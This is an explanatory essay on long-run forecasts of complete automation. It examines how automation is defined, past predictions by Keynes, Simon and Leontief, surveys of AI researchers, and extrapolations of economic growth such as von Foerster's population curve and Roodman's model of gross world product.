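# Long-run forecasts of complete automation: how they are made, what they rest on, and how economists and historians have received them

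## What would count as complete automation, and what kinds of forecast are there?

Complete automation is the state in which machines can do every job as well as people and at no greater cost. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, others not until the next century, and several economists work out what it would do to growth and wages without offering a date. Chace (2025), who coined the term "economic singularity" for the moment when the vast majority of people have no jobs, calls 2040 a reasonable possibility for it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

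Of those three dates, Chace's is about people losing their jobs, while the survey's two are about what machines will be able to do, whether or not anybody uses them.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that machines will do all the work may mean any of these:

- Machines can do every task that people now do for pay.
- Machines can do every occupation from start to finish, with nobody helping.
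- Employers have actually put machines in people's places.
- Human work no longer earns a wage.

Complete automation in the strict sense concerns what machines can do and at what cost, so it covers tasks and occupations. Replacing people with machines is adoption, which can lag far behind. The disappearance of wages is a further economic outcome that requires a separate argument.

Nursing shows how one of the claims could be true while another is false, because the job mixes different kinds of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says registered nurses' duties include assessing patients, recording their histories, giving medicines, operating equipment, consulting doctors and teaching families what to do at home. Nurses also lift people, often enough that back injuries are a known hazard of the job.

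AI developers already test their systems on part of that list. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe an OpenAI test in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Registered nurses are one of its 44 occupations, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work product. The test leaves out physical work and communication between people, which removes most of what happens at a bedside. (Nursing qualified because a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, a surprisingly high figure for a job that involves so much lifting.)

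Even if machines could do every duty on the official list, a machine might still not be able to work a shift. A nurse bringing one patient's pills may notice that the patient in the next bed is breathing oddly, and leave the pills to help. OpenAI concedes that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that somebody can write down. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse when they cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

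One reply is that deciding what to do next is itself a task, so a machine that can do everything on a list that includes it can do the job. Grace and colleagues make much the same point about their own survey, where they found the seventy-year gap between tasks and occupations surprising. How far the two claims differ therefore depends largely on how complete the list of tasks is. Some definitions do not require a complete list. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey, counted machines as human-level once they could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Hospitals would still need nurses under that definition if the tasks machines could not do included bedside care.

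Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Machines could then do everything in principle, but some work might take so much computing that it would be cheaper to leave it to people, in which case automation would not be complete as defined here.

The GDPval figures show how much of the cost can lie outside the machine. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review a machine's attempt. If the machine's work was not good enough, the expert had to do the task anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimate the time needed as

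time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the machine's time, R the review time, H the human's time and w the share of comparisons that the machine wins. GPT-5 took only a few minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total comes to about 360 minutes. A machine 90 times faster than the expert made the expert only 1.12 times faster. That win rate belongs to a 2025 model, but the formula also implies a limit that better models will not remove. Even if the machine won every time, the review would still take 109 minutes, and the whole process would be less than four times as fast as the unaided expert. The larger savings come only when people stop checking, which is one reason why the survey definitions specify *unaided* machines.

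Suppose machines could do all of nursing cheaply and without supervision. Hospitals might still employ nurses for years. American states require registered nurses to hold a licence, so legislators would probably have to change the law before machines could replace nurses. Some patients would also want a human nurse, though Restrepo doubts that this preference would last and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked the human touch. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the share of tasks that machines could in principle perform separately from the share that firms actually hand over after accounting for costs, profits and the friction of changing. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers often took decades to spread through the economy.

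Hospitals have so far adopted automation piecemeal. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift, including a scheduling system that nobody she can find is able to override. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes machines that carry specimens and move empty beds. In Taiwan, Foxconn estimates that the ward robot it makes saves each nurse two to three hours a day, according to udn's *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*. Machines can take over a fair amount of a nurse's day while the number of nurses rises. WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook* reports official projections that American nursing jobs will grow by 5.6% between 2025 and 2035, against 3.5% for all occupations.

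Finally, hospitals could replace all their nurses without making human work worthless. Former nurses might find other paid work, perhaps with families who want a person in the room, and in Restrepo's model people keep earning wages even after machines can do everything. Chace responds to the general hope of new jobs by arguing that nothing obliges employers to give those jobs to humans. Whether people would keep finding paid work depends on prices and incomes, so a forecast of what machines will be able to do cannot settle the dispute.

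### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Many long-run forecasts start with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its growth can follow two quite different patterns.

Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays the same. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives roughly the number of years it takes to double. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 30% a year, a common threshold for what forecasters call explosive growth, it doubles in a little over two and a half years.

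In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares two invented economies that both take 20 years to double the first time. One keeps doubling every 20 years, while the other's doubling time halves after each doubling.

| Size compared with the start | Exponential: years elapsed | Superexponential: years elapsed | Superexponential: years for this doubling | Superexponential: growth per year |
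|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 4 times | 40 | 30 | 10 | 7% |
| 8 times | 60 | 35 | 5 | 15% |
| 16 times | 80 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 32 times | 100 | 38.75 | 1.25 | 74% |

The two economies are the same size at the start and again after 20 years. The accelerating economy then doubles faster and faster, and on paper it becomes infinitely large in year 40. No real economy can do that, so the pattern has to break before then. But superexponential growth does not always imply infinite size by some date. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. If that pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, but the number of robots is finite in every year.

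Growth economists usually start instead from two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. Income per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, stays roughly stable. Gross world product also grows when there are more people, so it need not follow the same trend as income per person.

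Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units per worker and pays workers 60% of its output, so the average wage is 60. If output per worker triples and the labour share drops to 30%, the average wage rises to 90. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a milder version of this has already happened, and estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

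Complete automation matters to growth theory because it would probably end both regularities. Today extra machines are of limited use without people to work alongside them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Trammell and Korinek find that under almost any standard assumptions growth would then speed up dramatically and the labour share would fall towards zero. They also point out that steady growth is a recent anomaly in the longer run of history, since the world economy accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who starts from the last two centuries will therefore have a different idea of what is normal from one who starts from the last several thousand years.

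### Inside views, outside views and five kinds of forecast

Forecasters call this sort of reasoning from the record an outside view. It predicts from the statistics of past cases, while an inside view reasons from the details of the present one. To predict when machines will replace nurses, a forecaster could take an outside view and look up how long earlier technologies took to spread through hospitals, or take an inside view and estimate how soon a robot could do each of a nurse's duties.

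An outside view depends on someone's judgment about which past cases are relevant, so it is less objective than it sounds. According to Chace, economists have long answered predictions of mass unemployment by pointing out that centuries of automation have caused none that lasted. Chace replies partly with an inside view, that machines now replace knowledge work where they used to replace muscle. He also offers a rival outside view based on horses. The United States had 22 million of them at work in 1915 and has about two million today. Both records are real, but they support opposite forecasts, and we can't tell from either one whether people facing AI are more like the horses or the weavers of the past.

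Grace and colleagues write that nobody has an established method for making these judgments well, and that forecasters have to combine several noisy ones. Five kinds of forecast account for most of the long-run work on complete automation:

- Extrapolating economic history takes estimates of gross world product over centuries or millennia, fits a curve to them, and gives a date by which growth would become explosive.
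- Combining trends from several domains takes the pace of change in biology, technology and the economy, and gives a period in which all of them seem to point to something radical.
- Comparing computers with brains takes an estimate of how much processing a brain does and a trend in computing power, and gives a year in which machines would have enough.
- Modelling the economy task by task takes assumptions about which tasks machines can do and how much the remaining ones hold back output, and gives paths for growth, wages and the labour share.
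- Asking experts takes the judgments of AI researchers or other specialists, and gives a spread of dates with probabilities attached.

Surveys are the most direct method, since respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task or every occupation. The other methods need an extra step. A curve fitted to economic history gives a date for a change in growth, and the forecaster has to argue separately that automation would be the cause. A comparison with the brain gives a date for when hardware will be powerful enough. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and that of one human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, which makes the world's computers equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. That range is wide, and the comparison doesn't show whether anyone knows how to make the hardware do a nurse's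 job.

Task-by-task models have the opposite limitation. They deal most fully with wages, but they mostly describe what would follow if machines reached a certain level, not when machines will reach it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, calls the predicted paths of output "radically assumption-sensitive". The same advance in AI can lead to explosive growth or to far more modest growth, depending on what the modeller assumes about bottlenecks and the production of new ideas.

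## How have earlier forecasts of complete automation turned out?

Some forecasts of this kind are old enough to check. A forecast can be wrong about capability (machines could not do the work by the date given), adoption (employers did not use the machines they had) or economics (machines took over the work, but jobs, hours and wages did not change as expected). Of four well-known twentieth-century forecasts, only Herbert Simon's failed mainly because the machines were not good enough.

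### Four forecasts and what happened

Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He suggested that people might then share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. His argument rested mostly on compound interest. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and Keynes thought technical efficiency was rising by over 1% a year even in a troubled Europe. He wrote that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his own lifetime. He expected the resulting "technological unemployment" to be temporary.

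Keynes's hundred years end in 2030, and the working week is still far longer than fifteen hours. His growth forecast has held up well. Income per person in rich countries has grown at roughly the 1.4% to 2.1% a year needed for a fourfold to eightfold rise over a century. Keynes was also right that farms would need far fewer people. Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015).

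The mistake was an economic one, inferring shorter working hours from higher output. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), people could work much less if they were content with the housing and medicine of Keynes's day, but technology also produces new things that they want to buy. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more weight on distribution: working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then, which would leave other people less able to afford time off. Keynes had seen part of the problem, conceding that the desire to be better off than one's neighbours might be insatiable, but he thought that people's other needs could soon be met.

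The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) worked on a much shorter timescale. Its signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. They expected productivity to rise even faster and thought private firms might soon stop creating jobs in any significant number, so they asked the government to guarantee every family an income. As evidence, they noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. By their count, private industry's own efforts accounted for only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

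Unemployment then fell to 3.4%, which The American Interest attributes to the Vietnam War. A national commission that Johnson had set up reported in 1966 that it did not believe the economy was on the verge of transformation. It surveyed the 36 largest industries and found 16 unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. An early industrial robot, the Unimate, had started work at a General Motors factory in 1961, but labour was plentiful and few manufacturers wanted to pay for an unproven machine. The committee had therefore overestimated adoption. If the commission was right, the committee had also wrongly blamed machines for unemployment that came from weak demand.

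Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. (People usually cite the sentence from his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*.) Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original passage and found that Simon did not expect people to stop working. Simon thought they would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. By the principle of comparative advantage, it can be profitable to employ people at what they do relatively well even if machines do everything better.

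Simon's economic reasoning held up better than his date for complete automation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he called automation a "bogeyman" and pointed out that unemployment was below 4%. He also defended his forecasts of average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, which imply steady growth of about 3.5% a year. Simon apparently expected machines that could do any work and an economy that still grew at an ordinary rate, a combination that Trammell and Korinek's models make hard to defend. His forecast failed because he overestimated what machines would be able to do, and no machine in 1980 came close. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

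Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, did not believe that displaced workers would always find other work. He used the replacement of horses by tractors as an illustration in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). He developed the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief wrote that farmers could have delayed the tractor by feeding their horses less, and that workers can delay the computer by accepting lower wages. But machines keep improving, while there is a limit to how little a horse or a worker can live on.

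Leontief gave no date for the end of human work, so only his nearer-term worries can be checked. He saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, and in late 1982 it passed 10%, but the trend ended there. Conversable Economist lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5% or lower, though inequality did grow as Leontief feared. His detailed study with Duchin was milder than his metaphor. It covered manufacturing, office work, education and health care, and concluded in 1986 that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. His short-run error, like Keynes's, was economic, because demand for other kinds of work kept growing.

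Comparative advantage does not refute the long-run argument. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is relatively better at ploughing, because ploughing an acre means giving up only 5 ton-miles of haulage, compared with 10 for the tractor. A farmer who has both should have the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Applied to people, the principle implies that there will be something useful for them to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

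### How common was the optimism?

Famous forecasts may be famous because they were so wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) therefore examined a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. For a group, he used the median member's answer. Some people had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, and he didn't adjust those dates because there were about as many of each. He also classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert.

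Expert and non-expert predictions were similar. Twenty-one expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their careers. The data gave little support to another theory, that forecasters choose a date just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

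Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that both groups looked a similar number of years ahead. This is weaker evidence against the predictions than it looks, because somebody who correctly predicted an event twenty years ahead would fall into the same cluster. A prediction could also count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, which rules out the more distant ones. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence against the predictions, because their dates were often fifty years apart and most of them must therefore be badly wrong whatever happens.

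Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, but people who forecast human-level AI get almost none. Armstrong and Sotala add that it is easier to predict how long a lot of routine work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, but they seldom try to predict when anyone will prove it. Human-level AI is harder to forecast because forecasters don't know which ideas are missing.

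Credentials also don't help much in choosing whom to believe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field. They judged that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but it was wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers dismissed as an ignorant outsider, was much more accurate.

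Muehlhauser instead asked how many people had shared the early optimism. He read histories of the field, traced well-known quotations to their sources and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers exaggerate it. For instance, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was unreliable, with errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

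The best evidence for his view is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Most did not share Simon's optimism, but a majority still chose a date no later than 2022, which was too early on any strict reading.

Muehlhauser describes his review as incomplete and unsystematic. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to publish one. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A pattern in the predicted dates may therefore reflect the habits of a few social circles.

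### What a run of failures proves

Every predicted date for complete automation that has passed was wrong. That record was partly inevitable, because any date that passes before complete automation arrives is wrong, whether such automation is five years away or impossible.

The failures are still evidence about the forecasters' skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good forecasters' dates prove right half the time and poor forecasters' dates a tenth of the time, and that a group of forecasters is at first equally likely to be good or poor. Their first date then has a 30% chance of being right. After three independent failures, the chance that they are good forecasters drops from 50% to about 15%, and their next date has about a 16% chance of being right. After fifteen failures, the next date's chance would be about 10%, and it would stay there because even poor forecasters are right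 a tenth of the time.

Forecasts are not independent of one another. Simon and Minsky knew each other and judged the same early programs, so their failures should count as little more than one. Those failures are also weaker evidence against forecasts made by other methods. Heinz von Foerster, for example, used a fitted curve to predict an infinite human population in November 2026, and the roboticist Hans Moravec used trends in computing power to predict when machines would reach human level.

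The failure of earlier forecasts should reduce trust in the forecasters much more than it reduces belief that complete automation will *ever* happen. Suppose someone in 1960 gave it a 10% chance of never happening and spread the other 90% evenly over the next 180 years. By 2026, 66 of those years have passed without it, which rules out 33 percentage points. Of the 67 points that remain, 10 are for its never happening, so the chance of eventual automation has fallen only from 90% to 85%. The chance that it comes in the next twenty years has risen from 10% to 15%, because fewer possible dates are left. It is therefore reasonable to trust the forecasters less and still think complete automation is nearer. Only someone who had been sure that it would come by 2000, if it could come at all, should now conclude that it is impossible.

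The history of horses shows that forecasts of replacement can fail for a long time and then come true. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service predicted "annihilation" by the railways, and within three years the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one. But according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the railways also needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Petrol vehicles could eventually replace horses at almost everything, and by 1950 the American horse population was 70% below its peak. This is only one case, and people tell it because of how it ended, but it suggests that much depends on whether a new machine can take over one task or nearly all of them.

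Predictions of what machines could not do have often failed too. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and early critic of AI, argued in 1961 that translation required an intuition computers could not have. The mathematician Claude Shannon said more cautiously that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for the computers of the day. Machines now routinely translate documents, recognise faces and read handwriting. In 2015, Autor called the obstacles to automating work that needs flexibility, judgment and common sense "immense". Ten years later, GPT-5 matched or beat experienced professionals in more than a third of its GDPval comparisons.

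These mistakes are better evidence about feasibility than Simon's missed date, because each concerns something machines turned out to be able to do. But each covers only one kind of task. GDPval leaves out much of the work that Simon expected people to keep, in rough physical surroundings or face to face with other people.

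## Does the growth of the world economy since prehistory point to an explosion?

Some forecasters extrapolate from the history of economic growth, which spares them from having to judge machines. World output has grown superexponentially over the last twelve thousand years, and a curve that fits the record well reaches infinity around the middle of this century. Economists have a good explanation for the acceleration, but it relies on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in the twentieth century. The old pattern can probably resume only if something else takes the place of the extra people, most obviously machines that can do their work.

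### A population forecast that expired in 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people, not output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a formula to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)<sup>0.99</sup>

"Years left" means the time until late 2026, a date estimated from the fit itself, give or take 5.5 years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population in the formula roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. Population becomes infinite when no time is left. The three researchers, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of Friday the 13th was evidently a joke, but the formula typically came within about 7% of the population estimates. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted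 the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own day, and Napoleon to within 30.

Animal populations don't usually grow like this. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, then level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. They wrote that overcrowding, rather than starvation, would kill our great-great-grandchildren.

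The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For three decades the formula's estimates were slightly too low. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they were more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. The actual population fell below the formula's estimate around 1993, and by 2019 the estimate was three times the actual figure.

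The pattern had broken much earlier. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, puts the peak of population growth in 1962, at about 2.1% a year. Growth then slowed because people had fewer children, especially where more women were educated. The worldwide average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s. Even without that fall, the population could not biologically have followed the curve all the way to 2026. At the start of 2025 the formula implied growth of 53% a year, which would have required more than one baby a year for every woman and girl alive.

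Von Foerster and colleagues forecast what would happen if population kept growing as before. They wanted governments to prevent it by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate is now slightly below that. So the missed date does not prove them wrong about the previous two thousand years. But a pattern that had lasted that long broke down within a decade of their describing it, which is a reason for caution about any similar curve.

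### Why growth might speed up as the world gets larger

The idea of a law of acceleration goes back at least to the French writer François Meyer in 1947, but economists later supplied a more convincing mechanism. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from the fact that any number of families can use the same design for a plough at once, even though two families can't use the same plough at the same time. A population twice as large has about twice as many inventors, and everybody can benefit from each invention.

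Kremer's simplest model has three parts:

- People produce output using land and technology. The amount of land is fixed, so if technology stays the same, extra people reduce output per person.
- Population rises when income is above a certain level and falls when it is below, as Thomas Malthus argued. Each level of technology therefore supports a particular number of people. If land accounts for a third of production, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
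- Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.

It follows that the growth rate of population is proportional to population, so a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, population would have grown by a constant percentage.

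The figures Kremer collected broadly fit the model. In 10,000 BCE there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. In 1700 there were 610 million, growing by 0.33% a year, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. Between 1700 and 1960 population rose fivefold and its growth rate sixfold, close to what the model predicts. The fit is looser between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, when population rose more than fortyfold but its growth rate only about twelvefold.

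Populous countries have not generally been the most inventive or the richest. Kremer answers this objection by pointing out that ideas spread between countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians could use technology invented all over the world. A fairer test compares societies that could not learn from one another. Among these, Kremer found that societies with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth.

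New ideas might also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth would then rise with population to the power of about two-thirds, so it would still accelerate, but less sharply.

The same reasoning applies to output as a whole. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output thus grows fourfold in the first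 generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each time.

### How a growth rate becomes a date

To calculate when such a process reaches infinity, suppose that output y grows at the rate

g = s × y<sup>B</sup>

where s is a constant and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. At a B of 0.55, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before.

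The date follows in three steps:

- When y grows by 1%, y<sup>B</sup> grows by about B%. The growth rate g therefore itself grows at the rate B × g.
- This means that 1/g falls by exactly B each year. (In calculus, g changes at the rate B × g<sup>2</sup>, so 1/g changes at the rate −B.)
- Since 1/g starts at its present value and loses B every year, it reaches zero after 1/g divided by B years. At that point the growth rate is infinite, and so is output.

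The result is a simple formula:

years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

If B is 0.55 and growth starts at 3% a year, 1/g starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.55 a year, reaching zero after about 61 years. Counting from 2019, output would become infinite in about 2080. Growth would look fairly ordinary for a long time, reaching 4.5% after twenty years and just under 9% after forty. It would become explosive, passing 30%, only about six years before output became infinite.

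Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, and his median date for the explosion is 2047, 28 years after 2019. By the formula, the economy would have had to grow by 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019, but in his data it grew by 2.9%.

Most of the difference comes from where the two calculations start. The first starts with the world's actual growth rate, while Roodman's model starts with the size of the economy and uses the long historical pattern to calculate how fast an economy that large should grow. With his fitted values, that rate is about 7% for 2019. Accepting 2047 as a forecast would mean treating the slower growth of recent decades as bad luck and expecting growth to more than double immediately.

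The simple formula leaves out depreciation and random shocks, which Roodman's model includes. Depreciation hardly matters for a modern economy, because he estimates it at about 0.003% a year. Shocks matter a little more. With his fitted 7%, the simple formula gives an explosion in 2044, three years before his median of 2047. Shocks explain nearly all of that difference, but not the three decades between 2047 and 2080.

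### Roodman's model of the last twelve thousand years

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. He wanted an outside view to compare with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poor countries finish catching up.

His preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE with gross world product of $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars. That is four million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. They end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The ancient figures are rough, and Roodman gives the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series is mostly a record of population. His curve and von Foerster's therefore rest on much of the same kind of evidence. (The economist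 Robin Hanson interprets the long record differently, as a sequence of separate growth modes.)

Informally, the model is

growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup> + depreciation + random shock

The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last because an economy that shrinks also loses some of its capacity to grow. Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE many times to produce alternative histories. In a set of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

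Building the shocks into the equation also makes the estimates more precise. In tests on simulated histories where the true B was known, Roodman's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method Kremer had used. On the real data he estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so a B of zero, which would mean exponential growth, is eleven standard errors away. He estimates the median explosion date at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In his model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

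That last number is not a sensible probability for the real world, because it assumes that the equation is right and will stay right. Even the 16-year range is too narrow. Roodman uses one observation per decade after 1950, arguing that annual figures contain short-term swings that could bias B downwards. With annual figures, the median date moves to 2073. Extending the data back to 1 million BCE gives a median of 2041 with the ten-yearly figures and 2060 with the annual ones. These are all reasonable ways to run the analysis, and their median dates differ by up to 32 years.

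A better test is whether the model could have predicted periods it was not fitted to. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated many possible paths to 1820, and checked where the actual value fell among them. He did the same for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the lowest and highest simulated values, in no particular order.

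Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations from Roodman's model, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were correct, three given values would all fall in the top tenth only one time in a thousand. The four values since 1990 are all at low percentiles. The model therefore predicted too little growth during the Industrial Revolution and too much in recent decades, even though the fit already included the earlier surprises. When Roodman fits the model to the whole record, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but that is a much easier test.

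The equation fits income per person even worse. Incomes barely moved for thousands of years and then rose very fast, and the fitted model cannot reproduce both. In its median simulated history, income per person explodes before 6600 BCE. The model describes the growth of total output well, but for most of history that growth meant population growth.

The recent misses matter most for the forecast because they are in the same direction as the gap between 7% growth and 2.9%. There is good evidence that growth accelerated over the very long run, but the 2047 date also depends on growth still accelerating in 2019, and the evidence for that is poor.

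### What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that must eventually matter, and he suggests several candidates. Inventions take time to spread, so a real economy would grow in finite steps and become extremely large but not infinite. People would also change how much they consumed and invested as circumstances changed, whereas the model holds their behaviour fixed.

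Natural resources could change the outcome completely. Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up resources that renew themselves slowly. Output took off as before, but the boom exhausted the resources and output collapsed almost to zero. The simulation is crude, and Roodman hopes it is unrealistic, but it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years without going on to explode.

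Roodman's main conclusion is that the human economy is unstable. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, growth settles at a steady rate because Solow assumed that labour and technology grow at steady rates. Solow disliked models that ran off to infinity, and joked that passing any limit eventually was quite different from doing so "before Christmas". Roodman found that if every input depends on output, the economy almost always explodes or decays instead of growing steadily. He concludes that theorists of long-run growth have too readily assumed stability, and that output might one day soar, crash or do one after the other.

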